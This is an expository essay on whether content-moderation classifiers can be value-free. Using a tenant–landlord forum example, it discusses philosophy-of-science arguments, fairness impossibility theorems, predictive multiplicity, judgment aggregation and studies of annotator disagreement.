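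An older proposal, which Alexandrova traces to the philosopher of science Ernest Nagel (not the Nagel discussed above), would make such claims conditional. Researchers would say only that *if* well-being means life satisfaction, then long commutes lower it. The forum could likewise say that if harm includes making people afraid, the landlord post is harmful. Alexandrova replies that someone still has to choose the definition and then decide how to apply it. Researchers who define well-being as authentic happiness must decide what counts as authentic. Similarly, annotators with a definition of harm must decide how to treat sarcasm, or a victim who quotes an abuser. She also thinks a strict division of labour would waste what researchers learn about values from studying facts. For example, developmental psychologists who have seen the effects of orphanages come to regard attachment as crucial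 to a child's well-being.

Peters (2020), in *Values in science*, defends the conditional approach. Researchers could adopt the definition that most of a community accepts, or report how many people accept each definition, without adding values of their own. Anyone who chose the definitions while ignoring what psychologists know would be doing the job badly. Peters also notes that a value-laden definition makes the science value-laden only if defining terms is part of science, and people can reasonably disagree about that. A company could similarly call its software objective by treating its content policy as a separate, earlier step. But users who lose their posts are subject to both the policy and the software, so they have little reason to accept that separation.

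For Alexandrova the main dangers are *imposition*, when researchers build in values that the people they study have good reason to reject, and *inattention*, when they fail to notice that they have done so. She proposes three rules:

1. State the value judgements behind the methods and measures.
2. Check whether the result holds under rival value judgements.
3. If it does not, put the choice to an inclusive public discussion.

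Applying the second rule sometimes settles the matter easily. The post with the landlord's home address counts as harmful whether harm means injury, fear or loss of freedom. "Landlords are parasites" may not count as harmful if harm means injury or loss of freedom, so the verdict depends on the definition. Alexandrova's own example is a 2010 study by Daniel Kahneman and Angus Deaton, who found that a high income improves people's evaluation of their lives but not their emotional well-being. Whether economic growth makes people better off therefore depends on which of the two a government measures.

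For the third rule, Alexandrova cites Britain's Office for National Statistics, which between 2010 and 2012 asked the public whether its proposed list of ingredients of well-being was complete. Its final measure was broad, including both happiness and life expectancy. Alexandrova would go further and bring researchers, officials and affected people together to deliberate, though she concedes that this is expensive and might not work. A forum could do this on a small scale with tenants, owners, moderators and a housing lawyer. The result would deserve more trust than a definition the managers wrote alone, but it would still be an agreement among particular people, who might have agreed on something else.

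### What the training examples leave open

Even a set of labels that everyone accepted would not determine how to treat new posts. In *Are Algorithms Value-Free?* (2024), Johnson argues that even a superhuman engineer, free of commercial pressure and self-interest, could not build a value-free learning algorithm. Her argument begins with the gap between old examples and new cases.

Many different rules can fit the same labels. Suppose a simple classifier uses 20 yes-or-no features of each post, such as whether it contains an insult or names a group. There are 2²⁰, or 1,048,576, possible combinations. If annotators label 10,000 of them, 1,038,576 remain, and each could be allowed or forbidden. The number of rules that fit every label is therefore 2 to the power of 1,038,576. One of them forbids contempt for any group, another forbids contempt only for groups defined by traits such as race,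 and most of the rest follow no recognizable principle. The labels alone give no reason to prefer any of these rules over the others.

An engineer has to add assumptions in order to choose. A defender of value-free science would allow only assumptions that serve the search for truth, and would cite the criteria listed by the historian of science Thomas Kuhn: accuracy, consistency, breadth of scope, simplicity and fruitfulness. Johnson, building on Longino, gives two arguments that these criteria cannot be separated from social values. The first concerns the choice of criteria. Consistency with accepted theories favours the status quo, while some feminist philosophers prize novelty because accepted theories have often ignored women. Johnson argues that anyone who prefers one criterion to the other needs a reason, which will depend partly on social and political values.

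Her second argument is that a criterion can absorb the values of the society that uses it. American regulators approved the sleeping pill Ambien in 1992 with the same recommended dose for men and women. About twenty years later, researchers found that women were getting nearly twice as much as they should, and that many were unfit to drive the next morning. Treating all patients as one kind was simpler, but it meant treating women as if they were men. A classifier that learned a single meaning for each word, mostly from the majority's posts, would be simple in the same way. The Ambien trials did fail by the ordinary standard of accuracy, which can be explained without mentioning politics, but somebody first had to think women's results were worth checking separately.

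Johnson adds the argument from inductive risk and concludes that useful algorithms are value-laden in principle.

Sterkenburg, in *Values in Machine Learning* (2025), accepts that examples never determine a rule but finds parts of the argument from there to social values too hasty. He argues that the added assumptions can be beliefs about the subject rather than general ideals like simplicity. His example is a 1989 neural network that Yann LeCun and colleagues built to read handwritten digits. They designed it on the assumption that a detector for a stroke or curve that is useful in one part of an image will probably be useful elsewhere. This is a claim about shapes, and they made it because it would help the network read digits correctly. Sterkenburg also points out that even if no assumption about the future has an ultimate justification, as David Hume's sceptical argument suggests, it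 does not follow that social values provide one.

He further distinguishes these assumptions from general learning rules, which can have a mathematical justification. A common rule is to take a limited set of candidate models and pick the one that makes the fewest errors on the training examples. If the set is simple enough and the examples numerous enough, the chosen model will very probably do nearly as well on new cases as the best candidate in the set. For a finite set of *H* candidates, a standard version of the result requires

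*m* ≥ 2 ln(2*H*/*δ*) / *ε*²

examples, where *ε* is the permitted shortfall in the error rate and *δ* the permitted chance of missing it. With 1,000 candidates and both set at 0.05, about 8,500 labelled posts are enough. The proof makes no mention of landlords or politics.

The guarantee holds only if new posts come from the same source as the old ones, and even the best candidate may be poor. Most importantly, "error" means disagreement with the labels, so the guarantee covers only how well the classifier imitates the annotators, whether or not they were right.

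Sterkenburg himself agrees that values enter once engineers build something. LeCun's team trained their network with a mathematically convenient measure of error, because counting mistakes would not have worked with their training method. They could have chosen other measures, and considerations of truth alone did not determine the choice. Sterkenburg leaves open whether convenience belongs with ethical and social values. But he doubts that engineers can cleanly separate the design of a learning algorithm from earlier decisions about the problem, which such values clearly influence.

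His reply seems right about digits, but moderation is a harder case. Nearly everyone agrees which marks are sevens, and anybody could test the assumption about strokes. A moderation model needs some assumption about which posts are alike. "Landlords are parasites" resembles "refugees are parasites" in wording and "landlords are greedy" in target. Choosing which resemblance should matter more requires deciding whether contempt for a group is worse when its members cannot leave it. If an engineer relies on the labels to settle this, the annotators make the decision.

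### The charge that objectivity is an illusion

Waseem and colleagues go further than Johnson and call objectivity in language processing an illusion. They draw on Donna Haraway's 1988 essay about the "God trick", in which someone presents the view from one social position as a view from no position. They argue that this can happen at three points in machine learning. Designers work on other people's data, the data lose their context, and models can represent only what their data contain. For example, translation software renders the English "doctor" as the German word for a male doctor and "nurse" as the word for a female one. Each translation is right in some contexts, but presenting it as the only one hides the choice of gender. They conclude that removing bias altogether is nearly impossible and that existing methods correct only a fraction of it.

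The paper argues from examples and does not measure that fraction. Its target is also narrower than its title suggests. The examples count heavily against value-free objectivity, but not against several of the other senses Douglas distinguishes. The point about the n-word depends on one of those senses, Longino's objectivity through criticism, because people who knew how Black speakers use the word could show that the labels were mistaken. Haraway herself wanted to keep objectivity and improve it by combining openly partial perspectives. The practical lesson for the forum is to record who labelled the posts and which speakers' usage they knew.

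### The referee's call

In football, a goal counts only if the whole ball crosses the line. The game's lawmakers could have required only half the ball to cross, and no fact of nature shows that they chose correctly. But given the rule, whether the ball crossed is a matter of fact, which even a supporter who hates the rule can see on the replay.

Some moderation verdicts are objective in the same way. If the forum bans posting a person's home address without consent, even someone who considers the rule foolish can agree that the address post breaks it. Peters's defence of conditional claims supports this. As long as the definitions stay explicit, whether a conclusion holds doesn't depend on whether the person drawing it endorses the values behind those definitions.

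The analogy weakens as the rule gets vaguer. Referees also judge whether a tackle used excessive force, and experts often disagree about that even after watching a replay. Deciding whether a post is "hateful or threatening" is much more like judging excessive force than judging whether the ball crossed the goal line. A deletion, like a referee's decision, can be final and still be wrong. The goal-line camera provides evidence independent of the referee's opinion, but a second reading of the landlord post usually provides another opinion.

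How the software learned the rule also matters. A conventional classifier is trained on thousands of past decisions without the written rule, while a language model with a policy prompt has at least been given the rule. In either case, the forum can defend "this post breaks rule 4" more easily than "this post is harmful", because the second claim leaves out the rule on which the verdict depends.

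### If there are moral facts about harm

Moral realists believe that some moral claims are true whatever anyone thinks of them. Thomas Nagel, a realist, argued that everyone has a reason to want severe pain to stop, whoever is suffering it. Thick concepts may offer realists some support. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Additional Debates about Thick Concepts and Their Significance* raises the question of whether evaluative facts must exist if statements using thick terms are sometimes true and no neutral expression covers the same cases.

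If realists are right, a model might track the facts about harm even though it learned from fallible people. Suppose each annotator independently has a 60 percent chance of labelling a post correctly. A majority vote of five annotators will be right about 68 percent of the time, and a majority vote of 101 about 98 percent. A model trained on a great many judgements could therefore be more reliable than any individual annotator. But if a shared prejudice lowers each annotator's chance of being right to 40 percent, the majority vote of 101 will be wrong about 98 percent of the time.

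The managers would need a check that did not rely on the same judgements to find out which situation they were in. People can test a thermometer in melting ice, but there is no equivalent test for harm. A classifier built in Charleston in 1835 might have been trained on the labels of respectable white citizens, many of whom regarded pamphlets against slavery as dangerous incitement. If its classifications had somehow matched the moral truth, it would have scored badly on a test set labelled by those citizens, and its engineers would have corrected it.

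Agreement between several models is weak evidence too, because they learn from much of the same text. The moral distinctions that Yu and colleagues found inside language models add little evidence, because they matched labels that people had given to Reddit posts.

Judgements of harm can be partly checked, because many rest on factual claims, such as the claim that posts like the landlord one lead to attacks. Researchers can test those claims, and a judgement that loses its factual support should lose some credibility. They cannot test in the same way how much an owner's fear should count against a tenant's freedom to complain. If a model's answer to that question differed from every annotator's, its answer might be better than theirs or the model might be malfunctioning, and the managers would have to decide which by weighing the reasons it gave against their own.

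## Mathematical limits on treating everyone alike

Suppose tenants and owners settled that argument and agreed on the correct label for every past post on the forum. The software would still misjudge some new posts, and somebody would have to decide which mistakes to risk and whose posts they should affect. Even well-intentioned people could not avoid these decisions, because several things people want from a fair system are mathematically incompatible.

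### Which mistake is worse

Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, argued that scientists face the same kind of decision. Evidence never completely proves a hypothesis, so a scientist who accepts one has decided that the evidence is strong enough. How strong it needs to be depends on how bad a mistake would be. A manufacturer should be surer that a drug contains no lethal dose of a toxic ingredient than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. This is called the argument from inductive risk, after a term the philosopher Carl Hempel coined later.

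A little algebra turns the argument into a rule for moderators. Let *q* be the probability that a post breaks the policy, *c*FP the cost of wrongly removing an acceptable post, and *c*FN the cost of leaving a forbidden one up. Removing the post has an expected cost of (1 − *q*) × *c*FP, and leaving it up has an expected cost of *q* × *c*FN. Removal is the cheaper choice when

*q* > *c*FP / (*c*FP + *c*FN).

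If a wrong removal is four times as bad as a missed violation, the threshold for removing a post is a 4/(4 + 1), or 0.8, probability that it breaks the policy. If a missed violation is four times as bad as a wrong removal, the threshold is 0.2. A forum with the higher threshold leaves up a post that has an even chance of breaking the policy, while a forum with the lower one removes it, even if both have the same policy and evidence.

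The rule also works in reverse, since any threshold implies how bad one mistake is relative to the other, even if no one at the forum has thought about it. A threshold of 0.5 implies that the two mistakes are equally bad, while 0.95 implies that one wrong removal is as bad as 19 missed violations. The landlord post, at 0.74, should come down only if a wrong removal is less than about 2.8 times as bad as a miss.

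All this assumes that scores are accurate probabilities, so that 74 percent of posts scoring 0.74 break the policy, but many classifiers' scores are not accurate in this way. It also assumes that correct decisions do no harm and that all mistakes of the same type are equally harmful. Missing a death threat is worse than missing an insult, so a forum would find it hard to justify using one threshold for both. The harm from a mistake can also change with events, and platforms have changed their thresholds during conflicts.

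Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, used the same reasoning about expected value to reach a different conclusion from Rudner's. Suppose tests make it very probable that a batch of polio vaccine contains no active virus. Whether that is probable enough to accept the hypothesis depends on whether the vaccine is for children or for pet monkeys, which the hypothesis doesn't specify. Jeffrey concluded that scientists should report probabilities instead of accepting or rejecting hypotheses, and let the people who act on those probabilities weigh the consequences. A classifier with an adjustable threshold seems to fit this picture. It returns a score of 0.74, and the managers decide what to do. If scoring and deciding were fully separate, the score could be neutral about how bad each kind of mistake is, even though the forum could not be.

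Rudner had anticipated this reply. He argued that a scientist who reports a probability of 0.74 has accepted the hypothesis that the probability is 0.74, which again requires judging whether the evidence is good enough. According to Johnson, Jeffrey's defenders answer that having a degree of confidence is not the same as accepting a hypothesis. They have a point, but it does not help the forum much, because its engineers still have to decide when the model is reliable enough to release.

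Douglas's stronger objection to Jeffrey, in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science*, is that researchers risk mistakes long before they report a result, when they choose methods and decide how to record unclear data. In studies of whether dioxins cause cancer in laboratory animals, a stricter test of statistical significance produces fewer false positives but misses more real effects. Only a better experiment reduces both errors. Readers may not know which risks the researchers took.

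Labelling is one of these earlier stages in moderation. Suppose annotators are unsure about 100 posts like the landlord one. They forbid 80 if instructed to forbid a post when in doubt, but only 40 if instructed to give the author the benefit of the doubt. A classifier that fits their labels well would score such posts at about 0.8 under the first instruction and 0.4 under the second. Managers who then set a threshold based on which errors they consider worse would not know that the score already reflected the instruction writers' judgment on that question.

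Some systems don't report a probability. Steele, in *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, accepts the critics' objections to Rudner's original argument but defends its conclusion for scientists who advise policymakers, partly by generalising his assumption about the form their reports must take. A guard model that can output only "safe" or "unsafe" is in a similar position, because someone has already turned the probability into a verdict. Where a high score triggers deletion automatically, whoever set the threshold weighed the costs in advance for every post, and nobody weighs them again afterwards.

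### Why error rates differ between groups

Even after the managers have chosen between wrong removals and missed violations, they must consider how the mistakes fall on different groups. The best-known results on this came out of a dispute over COMPAS, a program some American courts use to score how likely a defendant is to reoffend. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported that, among defendants who did not reoffend, Black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white ones to have been rated high risk. The program's developer, Northpointe, replied that a high-risk rating was about equally reliable for both groups.

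Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed that both claims could be true and that unequal errors were a consequence of equal reliability. In the data, 51 percent of Black defendants and 39 percent of white defendants had reoffended. Whenever base rates differ like this, the following equation forces some error rates apart:

FPR = [*p* / (1 − *p*)] × [(1 − PPV) / PPV] × (1 − FNR)

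For the forum, *p* is the base rate of forbidden posts in one group, FPR is the false positive rate, FNR is the false negative rate (the share of forbidden posts that the classifier misses), and PPV is the positive predictive value, also called precision.

The equation follows from counting. Out of *N* posts by a group, *pN* are forbidden, and the classifier catches *pN* × (1 − FNR) of them. For every correct flag there are (1 − PPV) / PPV wrong ones, so multiplying this ratio by the number of correct flags gives the number of wrong flags. Dividing that by the (1 − *p*)*N* acceptable posts gives the false positive rate, and *N* cancels out. The derivation assumes only that each post is either forbidden or acceptable, that the classifier either flags it or doesn't, and that at least one flag is correct.

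Suppose owners and tenants each write 1,000 posts, and for both groups the classifier has a precision of 80 percent and misses 20 percent of forbidden posts.

| | Owners | Tenants |
|---|---|---|
| Forbidden posts (base rate) | 100 (10%) | 200 (20%) |
| Correctly flagged | 80 | 160 |
| Wrongly flagged | 20 | 40 |
| Acceptable posts | 900 | 800 |
| False positive rate | 2.2% | 5% |

The classifier is more than twice as likely to flag an acceptable post by a tenant as one by an owner. Yet flagged posts from the two groups are equally likely to be forbidden, and the classifier misses the same share of each group's forbidden posts.

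The managers could lower the tenants' false positive rate to 2.2 percent, but precision or the miss rate would then have to differ between tenants and owners. If they kept precision at 80 percent, the classifier would have to miss about 64 percent of the tenants' forbidden posts. If they kept the miss rate at 20 percent, precision would have to rise to 90 percent for tenants while staying at 80 percent for owners, so a flag on an owner's post would be less trustworthy. Chouldechova thinks unequal precision may be the best option in some cases, and finds that even a small departure from equal precision allows many more combinations of error rates. A precision of 85 percent for tenants, for example, would cut their false positive rate to about 3.5 percent and close more than half the gap. Engineers may not be able to build a classifier with those figures, even though the equation allows them.

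Moving the threshold does not reliably make classifiers fairer either. Achara and Chhabra (2025), in *Watching the AI Watchdogs*, tested four commercial moderation classifiers, partly on whether they flagged comments about different groups at equal rates. Raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.7 made the results fairer in some cases and less fair in others.

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for the scores themselves, before anyone sets a threshold. They considered three conditions. Scores should be calibrated in each group, so that 30 percent of the posts scoring 0.3 are forbidden, whichever group wrote them. Forbidden posts should have the same average score in both groups, and so should acceptable posts. All three conditions can hold only if forbidden posts make up the same share of each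 group's posts or the software predicts perfectly.

Calibration makes a group's average score equal its base rate, so owners' posts average 0.1 and tenants' posts 0.2. If forbidden posts average 0.6 in both groups, the owners' 100 forbidden posts contribute 60 to a total score of 100, leaving 40 for 900 acceptable posts, an average of about 0.04. The tenants' 200 forbidden posts contribute 120 to a total of 200, leaving 80 for 800 acceptable posts, an average of 0.1. The averages for acceptable posts would match only if nothing were left over, which would require every forbidden post to score 1 and every acceptable post to score 0.

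Kleinberg and colleagues also proved that the three conditions can hold approximately only when base rates are nearly equal or prediction is nearly perfect. More accurate software does reduce the harm. With 98 percent precision and a 2 percent miss rate in both groups, the false positive rates in the forum example would fall to about 0.2 percent for owners and 0.5 percent for tenants. Tenants would still face more than twice the owners' rate, but far fewer of them would lose an acceptable post. Replacing the software with people would not avoid the problem, because the proof applies to any method of assigning scores.

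A system can still be group-blind. The forum's classifier could give every post the same verdict when "tenants" replaces "landlords" and still produce the error rates in the table. The forum can therefore apply one rule to everyone, but it may have to give up something else if it wants innocent users in every group to run the same risk of being wrongly flagged. Johnson interprets the argument over COMPAS as a dispute about inductive risk. Those who want equal false positive rates think that wrongly labelling a Black defendant as dangerous is especially harmful, given how American courts already treat Black people. The forum would similarly have to judge whether it is worse to silence a blameless tenant or to leave up abuse aimed at an owner.

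The equation also takes the base rate as given. This is questionable even in the court data, because Chouldechova had records only of people caught reoffending, and police solve fewer than half of violent crimes. In moderation, the managers partly determine the base rate themselves when they define harm. Suppose 100 of the tenants' 200 forbidden posts broke only the ban on calling people parasites. If the managers repealed that ban, the tenants' base rate would fall to 10 percent, the same as the owners', and the fairness measures would no longer have to conflict. The managers could instead equalise the rates by banning polite tips on illegal evictions, if owners had posted 100 of those. Either change would alter the rates without anyone behaving differently, and using different annotators might alter them too. So when a company says that a group loses more acceptable posts because it breaks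 the rules more often, critics can reasonably ask how much of that difference comes from the company's choice of rules.

### Equally accurate, different verdicts

Equally accurate classifiers can get different posts wrong. Suppose two versions of the forum's classifier each judge 950 of 1,000 posts correctly. They could make the same 50 mistakes, or they could have no mistakes in common and disagree about 100 posts. The managers cannot use accuracy to choose between them. Researchers call this kind of disagreement between equally accurate models predictive multiplicity.

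Gomez, Machado and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Arbitrariness in Content Moderation*, measured how often versions of the same toxicity classifier disagree. They compared popular classifiers from Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, and repeated the final training of the best one 40 times. They changed only the random seed, a number that determines the starting weights of the model's final part and the order of the training examples. They discarded versions that performed worse than the original and ran the remaining 35 on four collections of posts. For 34.2 percent of the posts, at least two versions disagreed. They also retrained another classifier 20 times and kept 16 versions, for which the figure was 23.9 percent.

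Gomez and colleagues compare this to a judge who flips a coin in 34 percent of cases, which overstates the result. A post counts if even one of the 35 versions classifies it differently from the rest, so adding versions can raise the figure but never lower it. Two versions picked at random disagreed on about 8.3 percent of posts. When the versions did conflict, the average split was about 30 to 5, so a randomly chosen version would be in the minority about one time in seven, compared with one in two for a coin flip. The models were also weak by today's standards. The original classified about 83 percent of posts correctly in one collection but only 58 to 68 percent in the other three, and models that make many mistakes have more room to disagree.

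Gomez and colleagues tested whether the versions were just reproducing disagreements among people, using two further collections in which several annotators had labelled each post. The versions conflicted more often on posts that had divided the annotators. But they also conflicted on posts where the annotators were unanimous, so the training process must have added some disagreement.

The conflicts were also more common on some subjects than others. Versions of the main classifier gave conflicting verdicts on roughly 35 percent of anti-LGBTQ posts and 30 percent of posts attacking women or men. For the other classifier, conflicts were more than twice as common for racist posts as for posts attacking women or men. Gomez and colleagues call this discrimination, because some groups receive less consistent protection than others.

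These conflicts come from random seeds, so they are not evidence of a hidden political bias, but they do make verdicts harder to justify. If one version would delete the landlord post and an equally accurate one would leave it up, the managers cannot honestly tell the author that the policy required the deletion. They could run many versions and take a majority vote, which makes the verdict depend less on any one seed. Gomez and colleagues also cite earlier work on searching among equally accurate models for a fairer one, and the forum could likewise choose the version with the smallest gap between tenants and owners. If an equally accurate version has a smaller gap, the managers cannot defend a larger one as necessary for accuracy.

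### Three annotators and a two-part rule

So far each post has had an agreed label. When annotators decide the label by vote, the result can depend on which question they vote on. Suppose the forum forbids posts that target a protected group *and* demean it, and social status is one of the grounds for protection. Three annotators read "Landlords are parasites". Ruth thinks landlords are a protected group and "parasites" demeans them. Owen agrees that they are protected but considers the word ordinary political abuse. Mina finds it demeaning but thinks letting property is a business, which the policy does not protect.

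| | Targets a protected group? | Demeans it? | Forbidden? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Owen | Yes | No | No |
| Mina | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

If the annotators vote on the verdict, the post stays up by two to one. If they vote on each part and the forum then applies its rule, the post comes down. Each annotator is consistent, but the majority answers, taken together, contradict the policy. List and Pettit (2002) call this the discursive dilemma in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*. They develop it from a legal example where three judges must decide whether a contract existed and whether the defendant broke it.

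The conflict can be sharper when a policy has more parts. Suppose the policy bans a post only if it also encourages people to act, and each annotator thinks the post fails to meet a different one of the three parts. Every part then passes by two to one, and the forum deletes a post that all three annotators think the policy allows.

List and Pettit proved that the problem extends beyond majority voting. Their theorem concerns methods that turn individual judgements on connected questions into group judgements. If a method accepts every combination of consistent individual views, gives everyone equal weight, and treats every question the same way, it will sometimes fail to produce a complete, consistent set of group judgements that includes everything that follows from it. Mongin (2012) reviews several later impossibility theorems of this kind.

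A forum can avoid the dilemma by giving up one of the conditions. It can treat the questions differently by voting only on the parts of a rule and deriving the verdict from those votes, although people may disagree about how to divide the rule into parts. It can let a senior moderator resolve contradictions, which gives one person extra weight. It can also require a larger majority, which under List and Pettit's formula must be more than two thirds for three connected questions. With three annotators, that means unanimity, so Ruth, Owen and Mina would reach no decision on any of the three questions.

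*A Possibility Theorem on Aggregation Over Multiple Interconnected Propositions* (List 2002) proves that the dilemma does not arise if people can be arranged in a line so that, on every question, everyone who answers yes is on one side and everyone who answers no is on the other. If the number of people is odd, the majority's answers then match those of the person in the middle. Annotators who differ only in how strict they are could be arranged this way. Ruth, Owen and Mina cannot, because each of them is alone on one of the three questions and would have to stand at an end of the line, and there are only two ends.

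Choosing what to vote on also affects how strict the forum is. When a rule joins its parts with "and", voting on the parts forbids every post that voting on the verdict would forbid, and sometimes more. When a rule joins them with "or", as in "hateful or threatening", voting on the parts forbids the same posts or fewer. The managers should choose the method before they see the votes. Otherwise, they could get whichever verdict they wanted on the landlord post and still say that they had followed the majority.

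## Studies of whether people agree on what is harmful

Annotators often disagree about what is harmful. HateXplain is a public collection of posts for training and testing classifiers, in which annotators labelled each post as hate speech, offensive or normal. According to *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026), they disagreed on 48.7 percent of its 15,383 training posts. In the test set, they disagreed on 36 percent of the posts whose final label was normal, 51 percent of those labelled hate speech and 68 percent of those labelled offensive. In about 40 percent of disagreements, no annotator considered the post normal, and they differed only over whether it was offensive or hate speech.

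### Three reasons for a split vote

Annotators can disagree because they are careless and skim a post or click the wrong button. A post can also be ambiguous, such as "somebody should do something about them", so that two careful people understand it differently. People who understand a post in the same way can still disagree because they have different values. For example, two annotators may agree that "Landlords are parasites" expresses contempt for landlords, but one of them may think such contempt is a normal part of politics.

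A majority vote works well when annotators disagree through carelessness, because random slips tend to cancel out. When they disagree because a post is ambiguous, more context, such as the thread about the eviction, may clear it up. Neither helps when annotators hold different values, because a vote then only shows which view was more common among the people who labeled the post.

Labels alone rarely show why annotators disagree. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* interprets the cluster of disagreements between "offensive" and "hateful" as a sign that annotators draw the line at different levels of severity. That is plausible, but unclear posts would also tend to fall near the line, so ambiguity could produce the same pattern. Researchers can learn more by changing what they ask annotators to do.

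### Asking for an opinion or for a ruling

Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021), in *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, distinguish two ways of labelling data. In descriptive labelling, annotators give their own views, as in an opinion survey. In prescriptive labelling, they apply someone else's rule whether or not they agree with it. Disagreement in descriptive labelling may show that people hold different beliefs, while disagreement in prescriptive labelling means that somebody misapplied the rule or that the rule has a gap. Röttger and colleagues object that most datasets mix the two, so their labels neither represent a range of opinion nor follow one standard.

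They tested the distinction by randomly dividing 60 annotators into three groups and giving all of them the same 200 tweets.

| What the group received | Average agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| "Do you personally feel this post is hateful?" | 74% | 0.20 |
| A request to apply criteria, with a short definition | 73% | 0.15 |
| A request to apply criteria, with detailed guidelines | 94% | 0.78 |

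Kappa measures how far agreement exceeds what chance would produce:

*κ* = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The agreement score is 1 when annotators always agree and 0 when they agree no more often than chance would predict. Most labels in the opinion group were the same, so chance alone would have produced about 67 percent agreement. The observed 74 percent was a small improvement on that.

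Carelessness cannot explain most of the disagreement in the opinion group, because random assignment made the three groups similar and the group with detailed guidelines disagreed far less. The guidelines could reduce disagreement without changing anyone's mind about hate, since they only told people which standard to use. The result for the short definition is more worrying for the forum. That group agreed no better than the opinion group, and the two did not differ systematically in which tweets they disputed, which suggests that people fill the gaps in a short rule with their own views. The forum's rule is only "hateful or threatening posts", whereas Facebook's moderators had 300 pages of guidelines in 2021.

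Even with training and a written policy, annotators may not agree closely when the collection is larger and more varied. In *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation*, Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues (2026) asked trained native speakers to apply Twitter's own policy on hateful conduct to 540,000 tweets in eight languages, with three people labelling each tweet. The annotators agreed only moderately on whether a tweet was hateful, though they agreed more on the most extreme hate. Only about 3 tweets in 1,000 were hateful, and when a label is that rare, a moderate kappa (a measure of agreement that corrects for chance) can mean that annotators often disagree about which tweets deserve it. If kappa were 0.50, for example, a second annotator would agree with only about half of the first annotator's hateful labels.

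*Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026) cites earlier work on German hate speech in which agreement between annotators stayed low even with detailed guidelines. It notes that labelling becomes harder when annotators must separate hostility to a group from criticism of a policy. *POLAR* (2025), a multilingual collection of polarised posts, reports that annotators given standard guidelines still interpreted them through their own culture and politics, and that some terms had no direct equivalent in other languages. A global platform that translates one harm policy into dozens of languages would probably have the same difficulty, although polarisation is not the same as harm.

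### Annotators' beliefs

The classic evidence that values affect labels is *Annotators with Attitudes* (2021), by Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues. They asked 641 Americans to rate how offensive and how racist 15 posts were. Some posts were prejudiced against Black people, some were harmless but written in African American English, and some merely contained swearing. The participants also answered questionnaires about their beliefs, including one that measured resentment of racial minorities and denial of racial inequality.

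People who scored high on that questionnaire rated the anti-Black posts as less racist. The correlation was −0.57, which means that differences in these beliefs were associated with about a third of the variation in the ratings. Conservatives also rated the anti-Black posts as less racist than liberals did, and tended to rate African American English as more toxic. Race mattered less, with Black participants rating the offensiveness of the anti-Black posts at 3.85 out of 5 on average and white participants at 3.59.

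The first study used only fifteen hand-picked posts, but a second study with 571 posts and 173 annotators linked the same beliefs to lower ratings of anti-Black posts. These correlations can't show that the beliefs caused the ratings. But random clicking would not correlate with people's views on race, so at least part of the disagreement must come from how annotators see the world.

### How the choice of moderators affects protection

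If annotators' views influence their labels, the choice of annotators could decide which users a system protects. Chen and Lee (2026), in *Whose Judgments Count?*, examined this with 501,540 ratings that other researchers had collected from workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk. The data covered 16,221 American respondents and 102,463 comments from Twitter, Reddit and 4chan, with about five ratings per comment. Respondents rated each comment's toxicity from 0 to 4, then said that it should stay, that it should be removed, or that the decision depended on the context. Chen and Lee counted only the "should be removed" answers, 15 percent of the total, as votes for removal.

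The study first compared how different groups judged the same comments, holding age, education and political affiliation constant. This comparison can use only comments on which respondents disagreed, because a unanimous vote shows no difference between groups. On those comments, the probability of voting for removal was 33 percent for women and 30 percent for men. It was 39 percent for Asian respondents, 35 percent for Black respondents and 33 percent for Hispanic respondents, all higher than for white respondents. It was 33 percent for lesbian, gay and bisexual (LGB) respondents and 31 percent for others.

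On average, women rated the comments very slightly less toxic than men did, but they wanted more of them removed. So men and women seem to differ less in how toxic they find comments than in what they think a platform should do about them.

These gaps between groups are small compared with the differences between individuals. Krippendorff's alpha, a relative of kappa that allows for missing ratings, was only 0.14 for the whole collection. Respondents voted unanimously on 54 percent of comments, but five people voting at random, each with a 15 percent chance of choosing removal, would unanimously keep about 44 percent. The original researchers deliberately included many comments likely to cause disagreement, so the figures do not describe ordinary online conversation.

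Chen and Lee then simulated moderation in three steps, with 2,000 runs for each mix of moderators:

1. Draw 20 respondents to act as moderators, with a chosen share of men, Black people or some other group.
2. For every comment that any of them had rated, pick one of those raters at random and follow that person's vote.
3. Compare each group's average toxicity rating for all the comments with its average for the comments that survive.

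If women's average toxicity rating fell from 1.0 to 0.8, for example, the toxicity they perceived would have fallen by 20 percent. Chen and Lee call this reduction a group's protection.

As the share of men among the moderators rose from 10 to 90 percent, the reduction for women fell from 22.5 to 12 percent. Other groups also generally got larger reductions when more of their own members moderated. Four other pools matched the makeup of real populations: the American public, people who said they had moderated content, people who had not, and Reddit moderators, three quarters of whom are men. In all four, Black users got the smallest reduction of any racial group, between 10.6 and 13.5 percent. LGB users got a reduction of 9.3 to 11.4 percent, compared with 14 to 18 percent for everyone else.

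A pool that mirrors the population therefore did not give everyone equal protection, mainly because it gave each group influence in proportion to its size. Black people made up about 15 percent of the pool, so someone who was not Black decided roughly 85 percent of the comments. Majority voting makes this worse. If moderators vote in panels of five, Black moderators will form a majority on only about 3 percent of panels. A comment that most Black users and few others want removed will usually stay up. Proportional representation would protect everyone equally only if the other moderators shared the minority's standards, in which case the mix of moderators would hardly matter.

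Small numbers cannot be the whole explanation, because Hispanic users made up 14 percent of the same pool and had the largest reduction, 26.6 percent. But only 12 percent of comments had any rating from a Hispanic respondent, and nearly all of those had just one. If the simulation picked that respondent as the moderator, the same person supplied both the decision to remove the comment and the Hispanic toxicity rating. Some of the measured reduction may therefore come from people agreeing with themselves. The same overlap could inflate the gains for Black and LGB users in pools that contain many of their own members.

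Chen and Lee partly addressed the gaps in their data by training a model to estimate how respondents would have voted on comments they had not seen. The general pattern held when panels of five decided by majority. Black users remained less protected than white users until Black moderators made up about 60 percent of the pool, and LGB users caught up with others when LGB moderators made up about 70 percent. The exact percentages are less certain than the general pattern because they depend on estimated votes.

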